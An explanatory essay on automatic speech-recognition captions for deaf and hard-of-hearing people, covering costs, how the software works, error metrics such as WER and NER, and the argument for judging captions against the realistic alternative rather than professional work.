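# Automatic captions as an accessibility tool, and what they should be compared with

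## What captions are, how machines make them and how errors are counted

Captions are text that appears in time with speech and in the same language, ideally with labels for speakers and other sounds. For decades, trained people produced them. Now automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text without a human typing, repeating or correcting the words, also captions online video, phone calls, meetings and conversations, often where nobody had hired a captioner. Automatic captions can be compared with either a professional's work or whatever the reader would otherwise have had, which may be a professional, a friend's notes or nothing.

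### Who reads captions

More than 37 million people in the United States are deaf or hard of hearing, according to *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2017), and they use captions in quite different ways. Many people who have been deaf since early childhood have a sign language as their first language. American Sign Language (ASL) has its own grammar, so for them English captions can be text in a second language. Deaf adults score lower on average in US tests of English literacy, and some literacy researchers think that many deaf readers work out the meaning of a sentence from its content words. A wrong noun can make a sentence harder for these readers to understand than a missing "the" would. In one eye-tracking study that Kafle and Huenerfauth cite, deaf readers fixed their eyes on only about 30% of the words.

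Hard-of-hearing people often combine captions with their remaining hearing, a hearing aid or cochlear implant, and lip reading. If the text and sound arrive close together, they can use the text to fill gaps in what they hear and the sound to notice mistakes in the text. People who lost their hearing as adults usually read the spoken language fluently and seldom sign. If they have little useful hearing left, they may have to rely on captions for the whole conversation.

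How common each pattern is depends on who is surveyed. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) surveyed 216 regular caption users for Gallaudet University, a university for deaf students in Washington. About 57% used audio with captions, and about 28% always had the sound on. Participants who identified as Deaf were less likely to use audio and less likely to name English as a main language. The sample was unusually well educated, and 87% rated their own English as high, so the survey probably understates how many deaf people find fast written English hard.

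Second-language listeners hear the sounds but may miss where one word ends and the next begins. Unlike profoundly deaf readers, they can check a caption against the voice. The JCR, a magazine for court reporters and captioners, describes an Oregon State University study of 2,124 students in which 66% of those with English as a second language found captions "very" or "extremely" helpful.

### Captioning by people

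The most accurate captions come from people working offline (from a recording), who can replay a mumbled phrase, look up a name and have a colleague check the result. The *Pricing List* of 3Play Media, a large US vendor, gives $2.50 a minute for English video within four business days, or $150 for an hour of video, with a guarantee of over 99% accuracy. Big customers pay less, and the University of Minnesota's *Kaltura* price page lists the same vendor's human-edited captions at $1.50 a minute. Faster delivery costs more. Under a Minnesota state contract, 3Play Media's *Cost Data* lists prices from $1.90 a minute for delivery in ten business days to $6.00 a minute for delivery in two hours.

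Live captioners cannot replay what they hear. A stenographer presses several keys at once on a machine called a stenotype. Each stroke stands for a syllable, word or phrase, and software converts the phonetic code into ordinary spelling. Well-trained stenographers can exceed 200 words a minute. *Speech-to-text reporters*, a guide from the British hearing-loss charity RNID, reports that about 95% of words are spelt correctly and the rest are spelt roughly as they sound. A respeaker instead listens to the speech and repeats it clearly into speech recognition software, sometimes through a covered microphone called a steno mask. Respeaking is therefore partly automatic, but the software receives a single practised voice at close range instead of the sound of a room.

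When such a professional works for a particular user or event, the service is called CART (communication access real-time translation). The captioner may sit in the lecture hall or the doctor's office, or listen over the internet. CART providers claim at least 98% accuracy, but *Social, Environmental, and Technical* (2021), a study of captioning in small groups, notes that this figure includes corrections made after the event and that the live text is less accurate.

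Massachusetts's official schedule, *MCD08 Steno CART Captioning Services Rates*, sets rates of $108 to $147 an hour for jobs of standard length and $190 to $240 an hour for long jobs that one captioner does alone, plus fees such as $65 for preparation. The Oregon state office that arranges captioners for public agencies charges $110 an hour with a two-hour minimum, according to ODHHS's *Communication services*, so a fifteen-minute appointment costs $220. Kafle and Huenerfauth considered CART unsuitable for impromptu meetings and very brief conversations because of the overhead of arranging a transcriptionist.

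Automatic captions are much cheaper than human ones, though the gap depends on the job. For recordings, 3Play Media charges as little as $0.10 a minute for automatic captions and $2.50 for its standard human captions. For live events, it charges $0.60 a minute for automatic captions and $2.50 for a professional captioner, excluding preparation time. Many phone and meeting apps include automatic captions at no extra charge.

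A captioner is not always available, even to customers who can pay. 3Play Media reserves the right to refuse a live order if it has nobody free. The Massachusetts contract list, *MCD08 CART Captioners* (2024), had fifteen vendors for the whole state, ten of them with more than twenty years' experience and only one with less than ten. In the United Kingdom, NRCPD's register of communication professionals has 36 speech-to-text reporters and 1,594 sign language interpreters, according to its *Registration figures*.

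Most other evidence on supply concerns court reporters, who use the same skills as captioners and often train at the same schools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* reports 17,700 US jobs in the two occupations combined in 2024, projects no growth to 2034 and puts the usual length of training at two or three years. The Wall Street Journal (2026) cites an industry estimate, based on a different count, that the number of court reporters has fallen 21% in a decade to fewer than 23,000. Over the same period, enrolment in stenography schools fell 74% and about 42% of programmes closed, according to AAERT's *Court Reporting Industry Trends Summary* (2025). AAERT represents digital reporters, who record proceedings electronically and compete with stenographers for work, so it has an interest in describing the decline as a shortage.

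The National Court Reporters Association, which represents stenographers, disputes the word "shortage". Its *Pay rates often lead to replacing stenographic court reporters with digital methods* (2022) argued that most affected courts paid too little. California has since provided a partial test of that claim. More than 90% of its trial courts have offered incentives, including signing bonuses of up to $50,000 in Los Angeles. Yet California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California* (2026) reports a net gain of only 15.5 full-time posts between January 2023 and March 2026, against a need for 458 more. The state issued 176 new licences in fiscal year 2024–25 and has eight recognised training programmes, down from seventeen in 2010. Better pay seems to help, since the courts saw several quarters of growth once incentives took hold, but it cannot quickly replace reporters, who take years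 to train. Nearly half of the new hires were voice writers, who dictate instead of using a stenotype, so respeaking may widen the pool.

Even so, a given university or hospital might have been able to find a captioner, especially as many now work remotely. Automation may also have caused some of the shortage. AI-Media, a leading captioning company, produced most of its live captions by respeaking until 2023. By early 2025, an estimated 80% of its live output was captioned automatically (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025, *Fit for What Purpose?*).

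Untrained people can also correct automatic captions as they appear. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) had groups of three, mostly computer science students, do this for a ten-minute science video. The groups cut the share of wrong words from 9.3% to 6.2% on average. But 33 of the 60 editors said they could not follow the content at all while they worked, which limits how much students can caption their own classes.

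### How software turns sound into captions

A microphone converts sound into a string of numbers, and speech systems commonly work with 16,000 of them per second. The software cuts the string into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. For each slice, it calculates how much energy lies in each frequency band. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one side and frequency along the other.

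A neural network called the encoder turns this picture into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that each represent a moment of sound in light of the moments around it. This context matters because the same vowel looks different after a "b" than after an "s". Two encoder designs dominate among the open systems that *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares in a public ranking. The Conformer combines a mechanism for short local patterns with one that relates distant moments to each other. The other design comes from Whisper, a model that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper takes in at most 30 seconds of audio at a time, so software has to split up a lecture and join the results, and a cut can fall in the middle of a sentence.

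Next, a decoder turns the vectors into text. The fastest decoders use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each time step, a CTC decoder outputs a letter, a piece of a word or a blank. It then merges repeats and deletes the blanks, so that "c c – a a – t" becomes "cat". A transformer decoder writes the text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the sound and the words already written. Some recent systems use a large language model as the decoder. Srivastav and colleagues found the lowest error rates when a Conformer encoder fed a transformer or language-model decoder. The best CTC system ranked 34th for accuracy, but it processed 2,730 seconds of audio per second of computing, compared with 525 for the most accurate system.

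To turn the text into captions, the decoder or a separate program adds punctuation and capitals and writes numbers as figures. Another step assigns times to the words and breaks them into lines short enough to read. Speaker labels usually require a further program that groups stretches of speech by voice.

Each stage has its own weak points. Noise adds energy to the same frequency bands as the speech and hides the differences between similar consonants. When two people talk at once, their voices overlap in the spectrogram, but most systems output a single line of words, which usually mixes the two speakers or leaves one out. Rare names are prone to errors because the decoder favours sequences that were common in its training data. In one of the television clips that Thompson and colleagues used, "TikTok" came out as "tick tock". Accents and the voices of many deaf speakers also raise errors,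 because recordings of them are scarce in training data.

Captioning live speech is harder than captioning a recording. With a recording, the system can use the end of a sentence to help identify an unclear word at the beginning. A live system must either wait for more speech, which delays the caption, or show the most likely word immediately and perhaps replace it while the viewer is reading. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024) measured significantly lower quality in live mode than for recordings, and large differences between vendors and between individual recordings.

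### Counting the errors

The usual measure is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the caption with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. It counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A word error rate of zero is perfect, and the rate has no upper limit because a system can insert any number of words that nobody said. Suppose a doctor says the six-word sentence "The patient should not take aspirin".

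| Caption | Errors | WER | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient should now take aspirin | 1 substitution | 1/6, about 17% | Reversed |
| A patient should not take the aspirin | 1 substitution, 1 insertion | 2/6, about 33% | Kept |

The dangerous caption has half the error rate of the harmless one. WER measures how much typing it would take to correct a caption, but it is a poor guide to what the caption would lead a reader to believe.

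The word error rate (WER) also depends on how the tester tidies the text first. Testers usually remove punctuation and capitals and may treat "ten" and "10" as the same word. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, scored identical transcripts in 52 languages with three tidying methods and got average error rates of 35.7%, 39.6% and 43.4%. Tidying also hides mistakes that matter. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen describe a speaker who enjoyed talking to a woman but had hated doing so in school. The automatic caption moved one full stop, so that the fun took place "in school" and the hatred came after it. Because every word is right and punctuation isn't counted, the WER is zero.

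The NER score, which regulators in Britain and Canada have adopted for television, relies on trained raters instead. Here N is the number of words in the captions, E stands for edition errors, such as leaving out a point the speaker made, and R for recognition errors, such as "flour" for "flower":

NER score = (N − E − R) / N × 100

Raters deduct 1 point for a serious error, which gives the reader false but believable information, 0.5 for a standard error, which confuses or loses information, and 0.25 for a minor one. They also look at punctuation and speaker labels. In the aspirin sentence, "now" for "not" is a serious error, so the caption scores (6 − 1)/6, or 83%. The caption with the wrong articles has seven words and at most two minor errors, so it scores at least (7 − 0.5)/7, or 93%. Unlike the previous measure, this one gives the more misleading caption the lower score.

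Raters normally apply the NER score to whole passages, and 98 or more counts as good. A thousand words of captions, roughly seven minutes of talk, can therefore lose 20 points and still pass. Eighty misplaced commas or twenty errors like "now take aspirin" would each add up to that loss. A passing score is therefore less reassuring for a list of drug doses than for a news bulletin. The method is also slow, because raters have to check the captions against the original video.

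ACE2 tries to weigh errors without human raters. Its predecessor, ACE, which Kafle and Huenerfauth designed for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers, gives each error an impact:

impact = α × E(w) + (1 − α) × D(w, e)

E(w) is how hard the correct word w is to guess from its context, D(w, e) is the distance in meaning between the correct word and the error e, and α sets the balance between the two. Kafle and Huenerfauth compare two captions of a sentence about sending information to a recruiter, both with a WER of 25%. ACE, in which a higher score is worse, gives 0.28 to the caption that drops small words such as "on", "we" and "of", and 0.65 to the one that turns "lead recruiter" into "relief worker" and "teams" into "chains". ACE2 uses the same two components but, as *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) explains, estimates the importance of words with a neural language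 model, which can draw on more context than the word-sequence counts in ACE. It scores one sentence at a time, and researchers have no settled way to combine the scores for a whole programme; Thompson and colleagues took a plain average. ACE2 also has no special rule for negation, so whether it would catch the aspirin error depends on how much weight the language model gives to "not", a short and very common word.

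None of the three formulas accounts for timing. Latency, the delay between a word and its caption, is typically 7 to 12 seconds on live US television, while Thompson and colleagues took two seconds as typical for live ASR with proper punctuation. In a conversation, ten seconds is long enough for the subject to change before a deaf participant can answer. Latency differs from processing speed, such as the 525 seconds of audio per second above, because a live system cannot process speech before it is spoken. All three scores also correlate less closely with viewers' own ratings for automatic captions than for ordinary television captions.

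### How accurate the systems are now

On 27 March 2026, the best of 86 systems on the *Open ASR Leaderboard* had an average WER of 5.42% on short English clips, which include audiobooks, talks, earnings calls and meetings. The best figure was 7.32% for long recordings and 2.67% for five other European languages, where most of the recordings were of people reading aloud. All these errors were counted on recordings after the text was tidied, and nobody had to read the output live.

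The error rate was higher in a test on broadcast speech. Thompson and colleagues ran 70 clips of live US television (news, finance, sport, talk shows and game shows) through the ASR of AppTek, a company that captions for US broadcasters. The average WER was 17.2%, with wide variation from clip to clip. The two studies used different software as well as different speech, so the gap between 5% and 17% does not measure the effect of television alone. It does show that a leaderboard figure is a poor guide to how accurate the captions on a particular programme will be.

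NER scores vary just as much. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen gave AI-Media's automatic captioner, Lexi, a certification test for human captioners. It averaged 98.56 in English and 98.26 in Spanish, passing in both. It did worst on fast talk among several people. An English podcast with four internet celebrities scored 97.37, below the threshold, even before the raters counted wrong speaker labels. On the American television clips, AppTek's captions averaged 94.34, and only 4 of the 70 reached 98. Missing speaker labels, wrong punctuation and unusual names caused many of the errors.

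A small experiment by Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann helps show what such percentages mean to a reader. They showed deaf and hard-of-hearing people four parts of the same German video, with caption error rates of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%. The 24 people who completed the ratings found the parts at 2% and 5% significantly easier to understand than those at 10% and 15%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the experiment used one video with a professional speaker and clean sound. But if there is a threshold somewhere between 5% and 10% above which captions become much harder to understand, the best systems are below it with clear recordings, while the automatic television captions at Gallaudet were well above it.

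## The case for comparing automatic captions with the realistic alternative

The automatic captions that Thompson and colleagues tested on American television got about one word in six wrong, and few of them would have passed as professional work. But a deaf viewer whose only other choice is the picture without the words cares whether they can follow more of the programme with the captions on, and how much more. The case for comparing automatic captions with the realistic alternative, meaning what a given user would have had without them, rests on that difference.

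### The argument step by step

1. A tool's worth to a user is the difference it makes to that user.
2. That difference is the gap between what the user gets with the tool and what the user would otherwise have had.
3. Many people who use automatic captions would not otherwise have had a professional captioner.
4. A tool can therefore do much worse than a professional and still help, and anyone who compares it only with a professional may reject a tool that helps.

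This conclusion doesn't settle whether any particular captions are good enough to help, and the same reasoning can count against captions that are quite accurate. Suppose a broadcaster replaces a captioner who scored 99 on the NER scale with software that scores 98.2. The software still passes, but viewers are worse off because the realistic alternative was to keep the captioner, who was more accurate.

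The realistic alternative depends on the person and the occasion, so it can change several times a day. De Meulder (2025), in *Deaf in AI*, sketches a day in the life of a well-educated deaf person much like De Meulder, a deaf researcher in Utrecht. In an online meeting at work, automatic captions run alongside a remote sign language interpreter, and both struggle with the jargon. At the doctor's, the person could have had an interpreter but chooses a speech-to-text app because it is more private. At a court hearing, the person asks for a qualified interpreter, but the court supplies automatic translation to save money. A study that found the software "better than nothing" would be irrelevant to all three occasions, because the alternative was never nothing.

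The realistic alternative also depends on who is deciding. A student watching a recorded lecture the night before an exam can only choose between automatic captions and none, but the university that published the recording could have ordered human captions months earlier. So the student may be right to use the automatic captions even if the university was wrong to provide nothing better.

Without automatic captions, a user would very likely have had no professional captioner for a stranger's home video, but would have had one for much live television, where human captioners were already at work. Someone can also deny that the difference a tool makes is all that matters, since a deaf student may gain a great deal from automatic captions and still have a right to the same access as hearing classmates.

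### Demsetz and Mollick

The economist Harold Demsetz gave a general version of the argument in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention, and had concluded that the government or some other body outside the profit system should finance research. Demsetz objected that Arrow had found fault with markets without showing that a government would do better. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter on Demsetz from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, likens Arrow's reasoning to that of a skating judge who watches one skater and then gives the prize to another who has not yet skated.

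Demsetz called the habit of comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one the "nirvana approach", and identified three fallacies that go with it. People commit the "grass is always greener" fallacy when they assume that an untried option works well. They commit the "free lunch" fallacy when they call a shortfall wasteful without counting the cost of removing it. For example, when Arrow complained that the economy lacked certain contracts for passing risk to other people, Demsetz replied that such contracts might cost more to market than they were worth, in which case their absence was no failure. People commit the "people could be different" fallacy when they blame an arrangement for problems that would vanish only if people behaved better than they do. For example, insurers leave some risks uncovered because insured people take less care, and Demsetz treated that carelessness as a cost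 like any other.

Each fallacy has a counterpart in arguments about captions. A critic who compares the automatic captions of a lecture with "what a captioner would do" may imagine a perfect transcript, though live captioners also make errors and lag behind the speaker. The critic may forget the cost of a captioner. An Oregon agency, for example, pays $220 for one at a fifteen-minute appointment. Or the critic may assume that every lecturer will book the captioner in good time and send names and technical terms beforehand.

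Demsetz allows people to measure real options against an ideal, provided they measure all the practical options and choose the one that comes closest (quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2021). Word error rate suits this purpose well, but it would be a mistake to score only the software against a perfect transcript, and not the friend's notes or the human captioner.

One part of Demsetz's reasoning applies poorly to captions. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to dig up, and Demsetz pointed out that nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. But when one party pays for a service and another benefits from it, the absence of the service is weak evidence about its value. A university would pay to caption a lecture and deaf viewers would benefit, so a lack of captions does not show that they were not worth their price.

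Comparing real options is also harder than recommending it. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz's own 1967 article on property rights claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one, and calls the article a perfect example of the nirvana approach. A captioning company makes a similar mistake if it claims, without checking, that its customers previously had nothing.

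In 2023 Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, proposed a related test for AI in One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard*. The test is whether the best AI available at a given time and place would do a better job than the best human who is able to help. His main examples were advice for people starting a company and coaching for teams. An experienced co-founder would be better than a chatbot, but many people with a business idea cannot find one.

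Mollick was more cautious about education, health care and mental health. Mollick wrote that "for many people, the Best Available Human is nobody," but thought the AI systems of 2023 could not do any of these jobs well or safely. The two statements are compatible because a tool can be worse than nothing, as when a person with no doctor follows bad medical advice.

Eastwood reports in *How to tap AI's potential while avoiding its pitfalls in the workplace* that Mollick, speaking at a 2024 event, also said people should check an AI system's output even when it passes the test, because they tend to "fall asleep at the wheel" once a system is good enough. This advice is hard to apply to captions, because the profoundly deaf readers who depend on them most cannot check them against the speaker's voice.

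The "best available human" and the realistic alternative can differ. A captioner may be available for $220, but nobody would have booked one for a two-minute question at a pharmacy. The realistic alternative may not even be a human helper, but the speaker's slides or the user's own lip reading. Other writers have shifted the standard further. In *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, McNeilly invokes the "best available human" against a panellist who had dismissed worries about AI writing because AI would never write like Shakespeare, but then compares AI with the average human. The average captioner may be much better than anyone a particular student could have had, or worse than an excellent one the student already had.

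### Using, buying and meeting a duty

People ask at least three questions about automatic captions: whether to use them, whether to pay for them, and whether an institution that provides them has done its duty. Each question calls for a different comparison, and a study that answers one may not help answer the others.

A viewer deciding whether to turn on available automatic captions needs to know whether they are better than no captions. Researchers can test this by showing the same videos to two similar groups of viewers, one with captions and one without, and measuring what each group understood. The group without captions should keep whatever else it would normally have, including hearing aids, the pictures and a view of the speaker's face. The test should also detect false beliefs, because counting only correct answers treats a viewer who confidently misunderstood a sentence the same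 as one who knows they missed it.

A university deciding whether to buy a captioning service has to consider what its students do now. In a class without a captioner, a deaf student may lip-read, copy a friend's notes or use a free phone app. If those substitutes work nearly as well as the paid service, the service adds little, even if it is far better than no support. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that uses these substitutes as students normally do. Notes that arrive after class may help with revision, but they don't help the student ask questions during class, so the study should measure participation as well as memory. It should also record costs, because the university could spend the same money on a few human-captioned classes instead.

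To judge whether automatic captions fulfil a duty to disabled people, we should compare them with professional captions, even if the user would not have had those. US disability law requires "effective communication", which means communicating as effectively with disabled people as with others, who in a lecture are the hearing students. The best study would therefore include a group of hearing people with sound, to show what equal access looks like, and a group with professional captions, to show how much of that access a good service can deliver. A trial that compares automatic captions only with no captions can't show whether the duty has been met, however large the benefit.

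Philosophers who write about exploitation draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thirsty hiker, lost in a desert, who pays a passing seller $1,000 for some water. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a fair one. In the same way, a deaf patient may benefit from a hospital's automatic captions and still get less than the hospital owes.

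It might seem odd to criticise a hospital that provides poor captions more than one that provides none. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called the principle behind this puzzle the "non-worseness claim". As the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians explains it, if A has a right not to deal with B, and dealing with B leaves B no worse off, then dealing with B cannot be morally worse than refusing to. The claim applies only if A has the right to refuse. A hobbyist who posts a video with rough captions may well have that right, but a hospital with a legal duty to communicate effectively does not, so it cannot defend its captions by pointing out that it might have provided nothing. The blog also suggests that the puzzle may show neglect to be worse than people think, so if automatic captions help a great deal, that is a reason to take the earlier lack of captions more seriously.

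Medical researchers had a much graver argument about comparison groups in the 1990s. A long course of the drug AZT, known as the 076 protocol, made mothers much less likely to pass HIV to their babies, but it cost about $800 per mother. Some of the countries with the most infections spent about $8 per person a year on health care. Researchers there tested a shorter, cheaper course against a placebo. Critics led by Marcia Angell, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that the women in the comparison group should have received the best known treatment.

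The placebo trial could show whether the short course was better than no treatment, which was what most of those women had. A trial against the 076 protocol could show how much less protection the cheaper course gave them. London (2001), in *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research*, points out that Angell's preferred design also had an ethical problem, because doctors had good reason to expect the short course to be less effective than the long one. Some women would have received the worse treatment in either trial.

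London proposes a standard between the local situation and the best treatment anywhere. It is the most effective treatment that a population could practically attain and sustain, and it is meant partly to stop researchers from exploiting people's deprivation. Under this standard, a university that could afford captioners but had never tried to hire any could not justify comparing automatic captions with no captions by saying that its students had nothing. A village school would not have to compare them with a service that it could not obtain at any realistic price. The ethical problem for researchers is smaller with captions, at least in short tests. Leaving a volunteer without captions for a ten-minute video does little harm, but leaving a deaf student without them for a term would be hard to justify.

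### An invented example

Suppose a university has 10,000 minutes of video and can afford human captions for only 300 of them, while automatic captions are free. Suppose also that deaf viewers understand 90% of a video with human captions, 70% with automatic captions and 20% without captions. These figures are invented.

| Captions provided | Calculation | Average understood |
|---|---|---|
| Human on 300 minutes, none on the rest | (300 × 90% + 9,700 × 20%) / 10,000 | 22.1% |
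| Automatic on everything | 10,000 × 70% / 10,000 | 70.0% |
| Human on 300 minutes, automatic on the rest | (300 × 90% + 9,700 × 70%) / 10,000 | 70.6% |

Viewers understand more of a video with human captions than with automatic ones, 90% against 70%. Over the whole collection, however, they understand less than a third as much with human captions, because 97% of the videos have none. Automatic captions would still do more good for the money if they weren't free. At 3Play Media's list prices for recordings, one minute of human captioning costs as much as 25 minutes of automatic captioning. On an uncaptioned video, human captions would raise understanding by 70 percentage points for that one minute, while automatic captions would raise it by 50 points for each of the 25 minutes, which is about eighteen times as much per dollar.

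Human captions add only 0.6 points to the average in the table, partly because the calculation weights every minute equally. If the 300 human-captioned minutes were popular lectures that made up half of all viewing, average understanding weighted by viewing would be 55% with human captions only, 70% with automatic captions only and 80% with both. Cancelling the human captions would then lower that average by ten points. Even in the original example, understanding would fall by twenty points among the people who watch those 300 minutes, though the overall average would barely change.

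So far the example treats a misunderstanding as no worse than a gap. Suppose now that automatic captions leave viewers confidently misled on 5% of the content, while the other 25% simply passes them by. Let a correctly understood minute be worth 1 and a misleading minute cost *h*. Automatic captions are then worth 0.70 − 0.05*h* per minute. With no captions, if viewers are never misled, the value is 0.20. The two are equal when

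*h* = (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 0.50 / 0.05 = 10

If being misled does more than ten times as much harm as a correct understanding does good, the automatic captions are worse than none. The harm is probably much less than that for a comedy or a campus tour, but it could be far more for medical instructions, as with the caption that turned "should not take aspirin" into "should now take aspirin".

But people without captions get things wrong too. Lip reading is educated guessing, because many sounds look alike on the lips. "Pat", "bat" and "mat", for example, are almost impossible to tell apart by sight. Captions should therefore be judged by the extra understanding they provide divided by the extra misleading content they introduce, and this ratio depends on the alternative. The next table compares the same invented automatic captions, with 70% understood and 5% misleading, to four invented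 alternatives.

| Alternative | Understood | Misled | Automatic captions are worse if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No captions, nobody misled | 20% | 0% | 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 |
| Lip reading | 20% | 3% | 0.50 / 0.02 = 25 |
| A friend's notes | 50% | 1% | 0.20 / 0.04 = 5 |
| Human captions | 90% | 1% | Worse at any value |

If lip reading misled people on at least 5% of the content, the automatic captions would be better however harmful a mistake was. The captions have much less room for error when the alternative is a careful friend's notes, which contain less but are usually right.

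The same calculation can help the university decide which videos should get the 300 minutes of human captions. On a laboratory safety video where a false belief does 50 times as much harm as a correct one does good, automatic captions score 0.70 − 2.50 = −1.80, compared with 0.20 for no captions. Human captions that mislead on 1% of the content score 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The university should use human captions on its most popular videos and on those where a mistake could be dangerous, leave automatic captions on for most of the rest, and think hard before showing unchecked automatic captions on a video where a mistake could be dangerous.

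In practice, the 5% is the hardest figure to obtain. It can't be derived from word error rate, which counts obviously garbled phrases along with fluent errors that give readers no sign that anything is wrong. How often readers miss these fluent errors matters most in places like a doctor's office.

### The objection that "unavailable" is an excuse

Developers of sign language technology have used the same argument, and De Meulder (2021), in *Is “good enough” good enough?*, attacks their use of it. The paper is mainly about signing avatars, animated figures that turn text or speech into a sign language. Several European projects had justified avatars by the cost and scarcity of interpreters. One of them, the EU-funded Content4All (€4.1 million), said its avatars would not replace interpreters and were for times when none was available. The lead researcher of a similar project in Amsterdam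 told a Dutch newspaper that a human interpreter was always preferable when there was one.

De Meulder calls this point about availability a red herring. Health services had already begun to offer deaf patients video remote interpreting, with the interpreter on a screen, instead of an interpreter in the room, and deaf people had objected. De Meulder expected avatars to replace live interpreters in the same way. In *Deaf in AI*, De Meulder calls this pattern "slippery slope rights", in which deaf communities reject a measure because of its limitations but it becomes normal over time anyway. By 2025 there were anecdotal reports from some European countries that deaf young adults were being told to use speech-to-text software when their interpreting hours ran out. These reports extend the objection from avatars to automatic captions.

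In the 2021 paper, De Meulder does not defend interpreters as the right benchmark either. De Meulder argues that technology should serve its users, deaf signers, and that interpreting is often a "Band-Aid solution" that works best for deaf people with certain privileges. De Meulder concludes, "Let's not substitute one imperfect system with another," and urges developers and deaf organisations to design a better one.

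The best reply is to accept what happened with video interpreting. If a hospital used to send an interpreter to the ward and now wheels in a screen, the patient's realistic alternative was the interpreter, so the comparison counts against the screen unless the hospital misdescribes what the patient would otherwise have had. On this view, De Meulder has shown why nobody should take an institution's word about the alternative, which is a reason to investigate it and perhaps to require records of past bookings.

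The reply needs a condition about which point in time the comparison starts from. Suppose an education authority pays for 100 hours of interpreting a year for a student, then cuts this to 60 because speech-to-text software has become available. Once the 60 hours run out, the software is clearly better than nothing, which is the student's only alternative, but the student has still lost 40 hours of interpreting. A student deciding whether to open the app should start from the situation after the cut, while anyone judging the authority's policy should start from what the student would have had if the software had never existed.

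With that condition, much of De Meulder's 2021 paper fits the argument. De Meulder writes that interpreting services cannot expand easily and are not equally available to the deaf people who use them. If so, a rule against using software until something better was available would most harm people who seldom get an interpreter, though De Meulder proposes no such rule. De Meulder accepts avatars for ordering coffee, checking into a hotel and following station announcements. De Meulder agrees with the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters that the avatars of the time were unfit for information that was "live, complex or of significant importance", but warns against treating all medical uses alike.

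Some deaf people would prefer software even to an available interpreter. After one of De Meulder's talks, a deaf audience member with reliable access to interpreters confided that AI might finally free deaf people from the interpreting system, with its logistical hurdles and loss of privacy, but that saying so publicly would cause an outcry. De Meulder also cites interviews in which deaf Europeans said they would accept AI for low-stakes exchanges that were short, one-way or unplanned, but wanted an interpreter for high-stakes ones that were long, two-way or planned. For a signer who reads English as a second language, replacing an interpreter with captions changes the language as well as the accuracy, so even captions with few errors would not be equivalent to interpreting.

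De Meulder's call for a better system is harder to answer, because the paper does not specify the system. Demsetz would have wanted to know what it would cost and who would run it. A detailed plan, such as a regional pool of remote captioners whom any university could book at an hour's notice, would be a real option, and a university drawing up next year's budget should compare automatic captions with it. But the pool does not exist yet, so a deaf student in a lecture this afternoon can't use it.

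## Online video that nobody would have captioned

A deaf student can ask a university to book a captioner, but has no such option for a stranger's holiday film on YouTube. Google had let people caption their own videos by hand since 2006 on Google Video and since 2008 on YouTube, according to Scientific American's *Say What?*. In November 2009 the company added automatic captions, using the speech recognition that already turned voicemail into text for Google Voice. The technical lead was Ken Harrenstien, a deaf engineer who had worked on DeafNet, an attempt to bring the internet to deaf people. He presented the captions in sign language in Washington, according to DeafNetwork's *Google and YouTube* (2009).

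### Why people could not caption it all

Google used software to caption videos mainly because there was so much video. YouTube (2009) announced that people were uploading 20 hours of video every minute, while only hundreds of thousands of videos on Google's services had captions. Shiver (2013), in *Improving Deaf Accessibility to Web-based Multimedia*, quotes 2010 prices of about $10 to $30 per minute of video for manual captions. At $10 per minute of video, captioning every YouTube upload would have cost $12,000 every minute, or about $6.3 billion a year.

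Uploads then grew faster than prices fell. YouTube (2012) reported that users uploaded 72 hours of video every minute, and *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Users' Prioritization of Genres of Online Video Content* (Berke, Seita and Huenerfauth, 2020) cites an estimate of more than 400. Even at the $2.50 per minute of video that 3Play Media now charges, captioning 400 hours of uploads every minute would cost over $31 billion a year. Few owners captioned their videos themselves. In early 2012 YouTube had 1.6 million captioned videos and 135 million that supported automatic captions, according to *YouTube improves closed captioning, adds new languages and formats*.

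These sums exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they assume that every video needs captions. Many uploads have little speech or hardly any viewers, and deaf people care about some kinds of video much more than others. When Berke and colleagues asked 151 deaf and hard-of-hearing people which of 16 genres most needed accurate captions, news and politics, education, and technology and science ranked highly. Broadcasters and universities make much of this material, and they can afford captioners more easily than hobbyists. The first channels to get automatic captions in 2009 included MIT, Stanford, Yale, PBS and National Geographic. If nobody would have captioned these channels' videos, that was partly because the institutions had chosen not to pay for it. Universities also have legal duties that hobbyists do not.

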